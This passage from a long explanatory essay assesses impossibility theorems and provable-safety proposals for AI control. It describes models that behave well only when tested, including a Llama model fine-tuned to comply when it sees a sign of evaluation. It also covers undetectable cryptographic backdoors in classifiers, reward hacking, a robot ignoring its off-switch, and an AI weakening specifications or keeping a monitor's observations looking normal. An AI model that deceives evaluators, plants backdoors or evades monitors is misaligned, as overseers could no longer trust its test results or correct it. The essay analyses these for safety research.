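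The proof relies on a safety margin that changes continuously with the parameters. If it does, a network whose margin is well above the required level stays above it after any small enough adjustment. Such networks therefore fill a region with positive volume, but the proof needs that volume to be zero.

The preprint covers non-zero tolerances with a separate "inheritance" theorem, but one step in its proof is reversed. A policy that fails on at most one input in a thousand also fails on at most one in a hundred, so the set of policies that meet the looser standard contains the set that meet the stricter one. The proof states the reverse. Yao reports that work is under way to verify the core theorems in Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, and Lean would reject this step.

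The preprint's own simulation also contradicts the zero-volume claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372%, or about one in 270) had a hazard probability below 1%. If safe policies had zero volume, a random sample would almost certainly contain none. The preprint presents the result as evidence that safe policies are rare, which they were in this small test.

Another argument is based on counting the $2^{2^m}$ functions that assign a yes or no to every $m$-bit input. If exactly one of them is safe, the safe share is one in 65,536 for $m = 4$ and one in $2^{1024}$ for $m = 10$. This result depends on the assumption that only one function is safe. If a policy must refuse one particular input and may do anything on the rest, half of all functions are safe, however large $m$ is. Rarity is also a poor guide to what people can build. Only one of the $2^{2^m}$ functions correctly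 reports whether an $m$-bit number is even, and a programmer can write it in one line.

Yao presents all five arguments as confirming an underlying paradox. People use machine learning because they can't write down every rule for behaving well in the real world, but according to Yao they would need every rule to give the machine enough examples. That follows only if learners never generalise correctly beyond their examples. If they sometimes do, the practical question is how often they get new cases wrong, which the paradox doesn't answer.

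### When a crease counts as a catastrophe

A few months later, in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao (2025) claimed that catastrophic failures fill almost the whole input space of any useful neural network. Most modern architectures are universal approximators, meaning that with enough neurons they can imitate any continuous function as closely as one likes.

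In this preprint, a "catastrophe" is usually a place where the slope of a function changes abruptly. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. The output of such a network resembles a sheet of paper folded along many straight lines, flat between the folds and with a different slope on each side of a fold.

One theorem gives a lower bound on the share of inputs that lie close to a fold. For a network with 100 neurons and two input numbers, Yao calculates that about 43% of inputs lie within 0.01 of a fold, and describes that part of the space as catastrophically unstable. But the network's output doesn't jump at a fold. For a single ReLU, moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.01, even at the fold. Folds can matter when they are steep and close together, but the theorem doesn't measure steepness.

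The preprint's general safety bound has the same problem. Safety there involves two numbers: $\delta$ for the size of a change in the input and $\varepsilon$ for the size of the change it produces in the output. The share of safe inputs is supposed to be at most

$$K \cdot \exp(-\alpha C / \delta^d),$$

where $C$ is the network's complexity, $d$ is the number of input dimensions, and $K$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The formula doesn't contain $\varepsilon$. If an engineer divided every output of a network by a billion, the outputs would barely move, but the bound would still classify the same share of inputs as unsafe.

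The two formulas for ReLU networks are also inconsistent. For a given network, fewer inputs lie within a thousandth of a fold than within a hundredth, and the preprint's first formula reflects this. But its second formula, for very large networks, implies that smaller disturbances make more of the space unsafe. Yao uses the second formula to calculate that the most complex safe network has a complexity of about 0.00003, measured in neurons or parameters, so a network with one parameter would be tens of thousands of times too complex.

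For networks with smooth units, the preprint cites a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney and infers from it that almost every smooth function has singularities packed densely throughout its domain. But Whitney's theorem concerns smooth maps from one plane to another, and typical maps of this kind have folds along curves and cusps at isolated points, which leaves most of the plane free of singularities. The preprint then reasons that since a universal approximator can imitate catastrophic functions, every useful one must contain catastrophes. This does not follow, because a class of networks that can approximate any function also includes networks that approximate functions without catastrophes.

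Yao's case is stronger for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered almost imperceptibly to make a network give a badly wrong answer. These are well documented, but the evidence comes from experiments on particular networks, and the density theorems don't explain them. Yao concedes that a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe, because ordinary data occupy only a small part of the input space.

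### Almost all programs, almost exact truth

Counting solvable cases can also make an impossible problem look easy. *The Halting Problem Is Decidable on a Set of Asymptotic Probability One* (2006), by Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov, studies Turing machines whose tape has a left end and continues forever to the right. If a machine's head moves off the left end, the machine crashes and never reaches its halting state.

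A randomly chosen machine with $n$ states starts at the left end of its tape. Until it repeats a state, every instruction it meets is new, so its head is as likely to move left as right. A random walk like this eventually falls off the end with probability one. About 8% of such walks last 100 steps, and about 0.8% last 10,000. If $n$ is large enough, very few machines repeat a state within 10,000 steps.

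So a simple procedure is to run the machine until it crashes or repeats a state. If it crashes, the procedure correctly answers that the machine will never halt, and if it repeats a state, the procedure gives no answer. As $n$ grows, the share of machines that get a correct answer approaches 100%.

The theorem is correct, but most of the machines it covers crash after a few meaningless steps. The proof also requires a tape with an end that the machine can run off. In *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems* (2005), Sven Köhler, Christian Schindelhauer and Martin Ziegler studied a real programming language with only eight symbols. They proved that any algorithm for the halting problem gets at least some fixed fraction of that language's programs wrong, at infinitely many program lengths. Roughly, this is because a short fixed opening can turn the rest of a program's text into instructions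 for another program, so the hard cases remain a constant share of all programs as length increases.

Alexander Rybalov proved in *On the Strongly Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem* (2007) that, even when the tape has only one end, no algorithm can solve the halting problem on any set of machines so large that the share left out shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows.

So the share of programs that are easy to check depends on the language and on how the programs are chosen. Pérez-Acle's percentages for small random programs therefore don't carry over to the code that AI agents write.

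A small relaxation can have a more impressive effect in logic. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which leads to a contradiction. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), replaced truth with a function $P$ that gives every sentence a probability, including sentences about $P$ itself. They asked for the following condition to hold for every sentence $\varphi$ and all rational numbers $a$ and $b$:

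$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\big) = 1.$$

The corner marks form a name for the sentence inside them. In words, if the probability that $P$ assigns to a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, $P$ assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Christiano and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that every consistent theory of this kind has such a $P$.

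The contradiction that ruled out exact truth still leaves a small error here. Let $G$ be the sentence "$P(G)$ is less than 1". If $P(G)$ were less than 1, the condition would make $P$ assign probability 1 to that fact, which is $G$ itself, so $P(G)$ would be 1. Hence $P(G)$ equals 1. This makes $G$ false, so $P$ assigns probability 1 to a false sentence. But for every number $r$ below 1, $P$ also assigns probability 1 to the claim that $P(G)$ exceeds $r$, so its error is smaller than any positive amount.

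This $P$ is a counterexample to the assumption that a task that is impossible to do perfectly is also impossible to do well. It isn't a safety tool, because no computer program can calculate it.

### Two systems with the same test results

People who accept some probability of failure will usually want to estimate that probability by testing. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that this can leave the most important question open, however many tests a system passes. The theorem has three assumptions:

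1. The evaluators see the system's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. A system can respond to clues that it is being tested.
3. At least two possible systems behave identically in all the tested interactions and differently in others.

The proof is short. If two systems respond identically in every tested interaction, any set of test results is as probable from one as from the other, so no analysis of the results can favour either system. The argument relies mainly on the third assumption, and Santos-Grueiro describes the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility.

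He illustrates it with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One possible agent avoids lava everywhere. Another prefers short routes and takes the safe path only where it sees plenty of guardrails. Both score perfectly on the tests, and more tests with guardrails wouldn't tell them apart.

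Suppose an assessor starts out 90% confident that a system is safe everywhere. She gives a 9% chance that it is unsafe in ways that tests would reveal, and a 1% chance that it behaves well only during tests. If the system passes every test, she can rule out the first danger, and the chance of the second becomes 1 in 91, or about 1.1%. Testing has then cut the overall chance that the system is unsafe from 10% to 1.1%, but more tests of the same kind can't lower it further. If she needs a chance of one in a million, she has to use another method.

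This theorem therefore does apply to the weaker standard. How much it matters in practice depends on whether systems that behave well only when tested could realistically exist. To show that one can exist, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to make Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, comply when given an explicit sign of evaluation and behave differently when given a request with the same intent but no such sign. He trained it to do this deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often normal training would produce this behaviour.

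The paper also contains a more encouraging result. Let $R$ be the setting, either a test or real use, with each equally likely. Let $Z$ be everything the system can observe, and let $I(Z;R)$ be the amount of information that $Z$ carries about $R$. Then

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)},$$

where $V$ is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of action. The reasoning is that a system can only react to the setting through what it observes, so its behaviour can't reveal more about the setting than its observations do. If $I(Z;R)$ is 0.0002, then $V$ is at most 0.02, and a system that fails 0.1% of the time in tests will fail at most 2.1% of the time in use. If the system can always recognise a test, the right-hand side is greater than 1 and the bound is useless.

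Test designers can therefore aim to make tests hard to tell from real use, but they can't easily find out whether they have succeeded. Even if a detector trained to distinguish the two does no better than guessing, a more capable system might notice a clue that the detector missed. Some tests must also differ from real use because letting an AI system attack a real power grid, for example, would be too dangerous.

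### Backdoors that no one can find

Cryptography gives a much stronger result about rare hidden failures than the trap in *The Alignment Trap*. A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets someone with a secret key control a model's output. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) how a dishonest supplier could add one to any classifier.

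Goldwasser and colleagues' construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether certain details of its input form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the output the key holder wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. For one training method, they also showed how to plant a backdoor that stays undetectable even when the buyer can inspect all the model's parameters and training data.

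Both results assume standard cryptographic conjectures, which online banking also relies on for its security. They also assume a malicious supplier. The proofs give no reason to think that ordinary training would create such a backdoor by accident.

Whether a model with this backdoor meets a tolerance such as one failure in a billion uses depends on who chooses the inputs. Inputs from ordinary customers will practically never contain a valid signature, so for them the model is as safe as the original. If the key holder is one of the customers, that person can make the model fail at will. The buyer can't determine by testing which situation she is in.

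But she may not need to know, because people can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, as Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). The idea is easiest to see when the correct answers follow a linear rule, so that $f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)$. A user who wants the answer for $x$ picks a random number $r$, asks the model about $x + r$ and about $r$, and subtracts the second answer from the first.

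In the simplest setting, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, $x + r$ and $r$ each look completely random. The model never receives $x$, so a signature hidden in $x$ doesn't reach it. If the model is wrong on one in a million random inputs, the user's result is wrong with probability at most two in a million for every $x$, including one an attacker chose.

The method requires knowing something about the correct answers in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain functions with a simple structure. No one knows a comparable rule for whether an email will help a criminal, so the method can't yet protect a general-purpose AI system.

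### The price of agreement

Another way to pursue adequate control is to make an AI system understand what people want. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) used game theory to study how much people and the system would have to communicate before they agreed well enough. He published a revised analysis as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026).

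In the model, $N$ agents, some human and some AI, consider $M$ tasks. Each task has up to $D$ states of the world and an objective that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents begin with different beliefs and update them as they exchange messages. They agree when, for every task and every pair of agents, their expected scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability greater than $1 - \delta$. This standard already allows small differences and occasional failure.

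Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of communication needs a number of bits at least proportional to

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

The proof is a counting argument. Specifying a score to within $\varepsilon$ means choosing among roughly $1/\varepsilon$ possibilities, which takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. The total grows with the number of tasks and pairs of agents.

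With 100 tasks, ten agents and a tolerance of 1%, the formula gives only about 66,000 bits, or eight kilobytes, ignoring the constant factor. Tightening the tolerance to one in a million only triples the total. The number of bits becomes prohibitive when $M$ is enormous, so Nayebi concludes that nobody can encode "all human values" and that people should agree on a short list instead.

A stronger bound applies to a narrower class of methods, in which each message shifts beliefs only gradually and the agents first work out a shared starting point. It replaces $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with $D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\nu$ measures how far apart the agents' beliefs start. If a state is a 300-bit description (fewer than 40 characters of text), $D$ is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Even beliefs that start very close would then take an impossible amount of communication to reconcile.

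These bounds assume that the agents are honest and perfectly rational, with unlimited computing power, and Nayebi points out that real agents can only do worse. But the bounds are pessimistic about the objectives, because they hold for the hardest ones the proof can construct. Human preferences have patterns. A person who objects to poison in one loaf of bread will object to it in the next, so nobody has to discuss each loaf.

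The same paper shows that agreement is achievable, with an algorithm that takes at most a number of messages proportional to

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2}.$$

Tightening $\varepsilon$ from 1% to one in a million multiplies the second term by 100 million, a far larger increase than in the lower bound. The guarantee also depends on agents being honest, so it offers little assurance about an AI system that misreports its beliefs.

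Agreement is also different from control, because two parties can agree on an objective and one can still make a mistake, while an off-switch may work without any agreement about values. If people want only to rule out a few specific outcomes, $M$ is small and the general bound is easy to satisfy. But rare events remain difficult. Nayebi argues that with limited samples from a large $D$, the rare states where a system does the most damage get too little attention, so some reward hacking (scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose) is inevitable somewhere. He recommends concentrating oversight on safety-critical cases instead of covering everything evenly.

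### What matters to someone who accepts some risk

Santos-Grueiro's theorem and the undetectable backdoors should worry this person most, because they undermine the usual way of learning that a failure rate is low. She might reasonably decline to use a system for that reason alone, even if it is extremely safe.

Her options depend on where the doubt comes from. If she is worried about a backdoor from a supplier, she could train the model herself, or restrict it to tasks whose structure allows the removal trick. If she is worried that the model recognises tests, she could make the tests more realistic or look for evidence inside the model. Santos-Grueiro favours adding internal evidence but notes that researchers can't yet show that a particular internal feature corresponds to reliably good behaviour.

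Nayebi's bounds matter to someone who plans to teach an AI system everything people value, and much less to someone with a short list of prohibited outcomes. The hardness of verification in *The Alignment Trap* would affect only someone who insisted on a tolerance below $2^{-m}$, which for inputs of ordinary length is nearly the same as insisting on perfection. The density claims about universal approximators give neither of them a reason to change plans, because they count folds rather than harms.

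## Proposals for provably safe AI and what the proofs do to them

A common reply to the impossibility theorems is that they rule out a standard nobody has proposed. This reply is right that no engineer wants a procedure that can judge every possible program, but only partly right that no engineer promises exactly zero risk.

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) collects more than thirty definitions of the control problem, which vary greatly in strictness. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote of keeping arbitrarily intelligent systems "strictly under human control". A 2019 interview with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes success as guaranteeing that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. But another definition requires only behaviour "broadly in line" with what operators intend, and the Asilomar principles, from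 a 2017 conference, call for verifiable safety "where applicable and feasible".

Reference 89 in the list mixes the two standards. Yampolskiy took it from the page of a 2018 Berkeley course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he lists under Andrew Critch and colleagues. One question in the passage is by what principles people could "maintain sufficient control, indefinitely" over entities more intelligent than themselves. The next is whether anyone could offer, before deployment, a formal solution that would guarantee the safety of such systems.

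"Sufficient" leaves room for a small accepted risk, while "indefinitely" sets no end date. Together they ask for

$$P(\text{harm ever}) \le \varepsilon,$$

which is stricter than a bound for one year and weaker than certainty. The word "guarantee" in the follow-up question could mean either a proof of that bound or a proof that harm never happens. And the passage is a question for students, so it doesn't show that anyone had promised either. Yampolskiy's complaint is partly about this: he says nobody has published a rigorous argument that the control problem can be solved even in principle.

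### Friendly AI and the trouble with trusting a successor

Much of the early work on proofs came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Yudkowsky used "friendly AI" for a system that would keep benign goals while repeatedly rewriting and improving itself. If each rewrite carried even a tiny chance of corrupting those goals, the risk would build up over many rewrites. Proving that each rewrite preserves the goals is attractive because it avoids this buildup.

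MIRI did not claim that a proof would give certainty about the real world. In 2013 its director, Luke Muehlhauser, published an article called *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*.

The group ran into a problem that has nothing to do with the physical world. Suppose an AI reasons in a formal system $T$, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, and takes an action $b$ only if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe. It is considering whether to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule with the same $T$. Before it does, it wants to prove that the successor's actions will be safe. It knows that the successor will act only on what $T$ proves, so it needs to establish, for every action $b$,

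$$\text{if } T \text{ proves that } b \text{ is safe, then } b \text{ is safe.}$$

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that $T$ can prove a statement of the form "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" only when $T$ already proves $\varphi$. So if the AI could prove the line above for every action, $T$ would prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. The AI can prove it only for actions it can already prove safe without the successor's help, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor.

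Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). One partial solution is to give the successor a slightly weaker system. An AI that uses $T$ plus an axiom saying that $T$ is trustworthy can approve a successor that uses plain $T$. An AI that starts with a hundred such axioms stacked on one another can approve a chain of a hundred successors, each with one axiom fewer than the last, but the final one can't approve another successor this way. The probabilistic treatment of truth in the previous section, which Yudkowsky also worked on, came from the same search for a system that can trust its own reasoning.

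Löb's theorem limits what an AI can prove about its own kind of reasoning, but this matters less when people, rather than the AI, have to trust its successors. People who already accept $T$, because mathematicians have used it for decades without finding a contradiction, can require every successor to submit a proof with each proposed action and have a fixed program check it. The AI still can't prove that this arrangement is safe, but people don't need it to, because they rely on confidence in $T$ that no proof inside $T$ could give them.

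### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's proposal for "provably beneficial" AI, developed in *Human Compatible* (2019), starts from a different worry, that a machine certain of its objective has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it. Russell would build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences and which begin uncertain about what those preferences are.

In the off-switch game, which Russell studied with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others in 2017, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Let $U$ be the action's value to the person, and let switching off have a value of zero. If the person blocks exactly the actions with a negative value, the expected value of proposing the action is $E[\max(U, 0)]$, which is never less than that of acting at once or switching off.

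For example, the robot might estimate a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person would stop the action if it were bad. So the robot has a reason to keep the switch working.

This theorem is about incentives and gives no probability of harm. Its result also depends on the person's judgement. If the person decides wrongly 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 2, the same as acting at once. If the person errs more often than that, the robot does better to ignore the switch. The advantage of waiting also disappears if the robot becomes certain about $U$.

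In *Human Compatible*, Russell hopes for a more ambitious kind of theorem, though it still falls short of certainty. It would show that a machine built from certain components, in a certain kind of environment, will with very high probability behave almost as well for humans as any machine of its capacity could. This bound would apply to one type of design.

### Code that arrives with a proof

The proposals that come closest to certainty rely on proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s so that a computer could safely run software from an untrusted source. The recipient publishes a safety rule. The program's developer sends the program with a proof that it obeys the rule, and the recipient's computer runs it only if a small checker accepts the proof.

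Suppose the rule is that a program may write only to slots 0 to 9 of a block of memory. A builder sends a program that clears the first $n$ slots, where the user chooses $n$. It reduces $n$ to 10 if the user asks for more, sets a counter $i$ to 0, and then, as long as $i$ is less than $n$, clears slot $i$ and adds 1 to $i$. The proof is of the kind that Kang and Kim described, and it rests on one claim: $i$ is never negative and $n$ is never more than 10 while the loop runs. The checker has to confirm three small facts:

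1. The claim is true when the loop starts.
2. Each pass through the loop keeps it true.
3. Whenever the claim is true and $i$ is less than $n$, slot $i$ is one of the permitted ten.

If a hostile builder removes the line that limits $n$, the first fact no longer holds and the checker rejects the program. The recipient doesn't need to trust the builder or understand how the builder found the proof. Checking a proof is usually routine, even when finding it is very hard. The halting-based theorems don't prevent this, because the recipient refuses to run any program that arrives without a proof, so nobody has to judge whether it is safe.

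As sound lists usually do, the checker leaves out some safe actions. Gumbau Mezquita notes that it rejects those whose proofs are too complex for it. He also argues, much as Santos-Grueiro did about tests, that a self-modifying system can fool any verifier that looks at only a finite set of inputs.

That is a sound warning about testing. But he extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many behaviours. A proof checker doesn't work by inspecting behaviours. The three facts above cover every value of $n$ that a user could enter, and the checker confirms them without running the program.

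In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose extending this approach to advanced AI, so that AGIs and the hardware they run on provably satisfy requirements that people specify. AI tools would extract what a large neural network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and prove that the code meets the requirements, rather than trying to prove theorems about the network directly.

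*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the same technique and one of its limits. A physicist can usually program a rocket-steering method she has discovered, but she can't write down how she recognises her mother's face. AI systems may likewise have abilities they can't turn into verified code, so a system built this way would be less capable than the network it came from.

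Tegmark and Omohundro say that their approach is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI, so some researchers do ask for a guarantee for the most powerful systems. The guarantee is that a system meets its written requirements, and it applies to systems designed to make such a proof possible.

### Bounds that hold relative to a model of the world

Most later proposals are more explicit about what the guarantee depends on. David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, among them Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, brought several of them under one definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself:

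- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces evidence that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

The verifier's evidence may be a proof that the system will obey the specification on all inputs, or a weaker assurance, such as a bound on a probability or a guarantee that holds only in the limit. Dalrymple and his co-authors grade the world model, the specification and the verifier on separate scales, so a system could have a strong proof based on a crude world model, or a weak test based on a detailed one. The lowest level on the verifier's scale is no quantitative guarantee, and ordinary testing ranks not far above it.

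Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, turned the idea into a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The condition for deploying a system, written there as a diagram, amounts to

$$\forall C \in I:\quad P(\text{unsafe} \mid C) \le p,$$

where $I$ is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. This combines the strict and the weak standards. The bound must hold for every condition in the family, including the least favourable, but within each condition some probability of harm is acceptable. The document's sample specification puts the limit at $10^{-4}$.

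Under Dalrymple's original plan, roughly human-level AI models would help people write the world model and specification, and people would audit every change. Models that might be superhuman would then search for proofs. Nobody would need to trust the search, because a verified checker would check any proof they found, as with proof-carrying code.

What such a proof looks like is easiest to see in a small case. Imagine a machine whose condition we can describe by its distance from an unsafe state. It starts five steps away, and each hour it moves one step further away with probability 0.9 or one step closer with probability 0.1. Give each distance $n$ the score $(1/9)^n$, so that the unsafe state, at distance 0, scores 1. The average score an hour from now is

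$$0.9\left(\tfrac19\right)^{n+1} + 0.1\left(\tfrac19\right)^{n-1} = \left(\tfrac19\right)^{n},$$

which is the same as the score now. A score that is never negative and never rises on average reaches 1 with a probability no greater than its starting value. So the machine's chance of *ever* becoming unsafe is at most $(1/9)^5$, or about 1 in 59,000.

Mathematicians call a score like this a supermartingale, and Dalrymple lists one kind among the certificates the programme might use. Within the model, it meets the requirement on the Berkeley course page for sufficient control with no end date. This guarantee depends entirely on the figure of 0.9, which somebody has to justify by studying the machine.

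Bengio and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence on one model in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their guardrail assigns probabilities to many hypotheses about how the world works and updates them as data arrive. Before an action, it looks for the hypothesis, among those still plausible, under which the action is most dangerous. If that danger is too high, it blocks the action.

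The approach works if the true hypothesis remains among the plausible ones, and probability theory gives some reason to expect that it will. If the true hypothesis starts with probability $\pi$, then for any chosen $\delta$, the chance that its probability ever falls to $\delta\pi$ or below is at most $\delta$. With $\pi$ at one in a thousand and $\delta$ at 1%, a guardrail that considers every hypothesis with a probability above one in 100,000 has at least a 99% chance of never excluding the true one. But the true hypothesis has to be on the list from the beginning, and the guardrail has to calculate the probabilities correctly. Lowering $\delta$ means taking more far-fetched hypotheses seriously, so the guardrail will block more harmless actions.

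### Which proposals the theorems reach

None of these proposals requires a procedure that classifies all programs correctly, so the theorems from Alfonseca and colleagues onwards don't refute any of them outright. The closest thing to a refutation is an argument from Löb's theorem, which applies to an AI that insists on certifying an endless line of successors in its own logic.

| Proposal | Strength of the claim | Systems covered | Effect of the proofs |
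|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Herreshoff: self-trusting AI | Proof that a successor's actions are safe | An AI and all its successors | Refuted if every successor uses the same logic; finite chains survive |
| Russell: provably beneficial AI | High probability of near-best behaviour | Designs that are uncertain about human preferences | Missed |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Certainty that the system meets its requirements | Software and hardware built to come with proofs | Constrained |
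| *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* | Proof or probability bound, relative to a world model | An AI with the equipment around it | Constrained |
| Bengio and colleagues | Bound on the probability that an action is unsafe | Each action, whatever system proposes it | Missed |

Proof-based proposals are limited because they must reject safe systems that have no proof. Builders can reduce this loss by choosing designs that are easy to reason about, and Dalrymple's plan included training networks to have this quality. The loss is most serious for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, because they need the approach to work for AGI.

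Yampolskiy's target, a recursively self-improving superintelligence that is 100% safe, is therefore a version of something serious people have proposed. His proofs would rule out the proposal only if it required people to approve such a system whatever code it chose to run. A system that must wait for a proof before each change avoids that requirement, but it is slower and less free than the one he has in mind.

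### A correct proof about the wrong thing

Provable safety faces a more serious difficulty outside computability theory. A proof shows that a model of a system meets a specification. Even if the proof is correct, the system can be dangerous when the specification permits something terrible or the model omits something important. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that because proofs concern mathematical objects, they cannot give strong guarantees about AI in the physical world for the threats that worry people most. Modelling how an engineered pathogen would affect a population, for instance, would require biological knowledge and measurements that nobody has.

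The sample specification from Dalrymple's programme illustrates the specification problem. It counts people as harmed by an AI controller only if they would have escaped harm had the controller done nothing. Suppose the controller runs an electricity grid that would collapse without it. If it lets the grid collapse, the specification counts no harm to hospital patients, because they would have suffered anyway. The formula was only an illustration, and Dalrymple would also specify what success at the task means, which should catch this case. Still, a few lines of logic contained a loophole that a hurried reader would miss, even in a field where people think hard about loopholes.

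One reply is to prove a narrower property. Nobody can prove that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless, but an engineer might prove that a DNA synthesiser prints only sequences that an approved authority has signed. The proof needs no biology because it leaves the biological judgement to the signers, who can make mistakes. Someone could still build a synthesiser without the safeguard.

The modelling problem can be put in numbers. Write $M$ for the event that the model is accurate enough for its proof to apply. Then

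$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm} \mid M) + P(\text{not } M).$$

If a proof puts the first term at $10^{-4}$ and the engineers think there is a 2% chance that the model has left out something important, they can claim only that the risk is about 2% or less. Improving the proof to $10^{-9}$ would hardly change that figure. The result can also be sensitive to the model's assumptions, as the machine five steps from danger shows. If its chance of moving away each hour is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the bound rises from 1 in 59,000 to about 1 in 1,000. If the chance is 0.5, the machine is certain to reach the unsafe state eventually.

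Supporters of provable safety concede the dependence, since they define the guarantee as relative to the world model. They also have a good answer to part of the objection, which is that a model can be deliberately pessimistic instead of exact. If engineers can show that the machine's chance of moving away is at least 0.8 in all conditions, the bound of 1 in 1,000 holds even if nobody knows the true figure. The Singapore Consensus calls models of this kind sound abstractions of physical laws and says that they "remain challenging to construct". A model that is too pessimistic is also useless, because no worthwhile system could pass.

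Another answer is to watch for signs that the model is wrong. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 revision of the ARIA plan, includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the model, and sometimes a simpler backup controller. This helps when a mismatch can be detected before harm occurs, as it might be with a slowly overheating transformer. It would help much less against an AI that was trying to keep the observations looking normal.

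Dickson's objection is strongest for open-ended harms that involve people, biology or politics, and weakest for software, where the model can match the real system very closely. Even for physical systems, a proof that rules out every failure the model can represent is useful if those are most of the failures. But the probability the proof gives is not the probability that the system will do harm.

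### ARIA's programme in late 2026

ARIA's programme has since moved towards software. It originally aimed to give AI the kind of quantitative guarantees that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. It planned its first demonstrations in areas such as grid balancing and clinical trials. Dalrymple hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that requires proofs.

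In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled the machine-learning part of the plan, which had been allotted £18 million. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities he wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme, later replaced him as director, and he became the programme's technical adviser. In her May 2026 thesis, she writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper "has become less likely". ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that events have falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

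The £59 million programme now concentrates on tools that let AI agents produce machine-checked proofs, mainly for cybersecurity. In September 2026 ARIA opened a funding round for security-critical software whose main security properties have such proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will attack what they build. The programme ends in 2027.

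ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as its reason for the change, not the difficulty of modelling the world, but the change still moves the work from the domain where Dickson's objection is strongest to the one where it is weakest. Work in the new domain can also build on earlier successes. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, describes a four-week project in which AI agents helped prove security properties of parts of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. When the researchers applied the system to older versions with known flaws, it identified the flaws and showed that the proof could not be completed. The project did not cover the whole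 app.

These guarantees cover particular pieces of software, not the AI itself, though they could make it harder for a rogue AI to break into systems. Ammann expects people's trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over finding proofs, and she wants people and AI to write those specifications together. A checker will reject an invalid proof from an untrustworthy AI, but it will accept a valid proof of a specification that the AI has subtly weakened. Ammann lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

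## What the arguments for AI catastrophe assume about control

Most people who predict a catastrophe from AI don't rely on the impossibility theorems. At least one of the several premises in their arguments concerns control, and it is usually a forecast that the people who build advanced AI will fail, or will probably fail, to control it. That forecast doesn't imply that nobody could ever control advanced AI, and one of the most pessimistic writers thinks that somebody could.

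### Bostrom's genie

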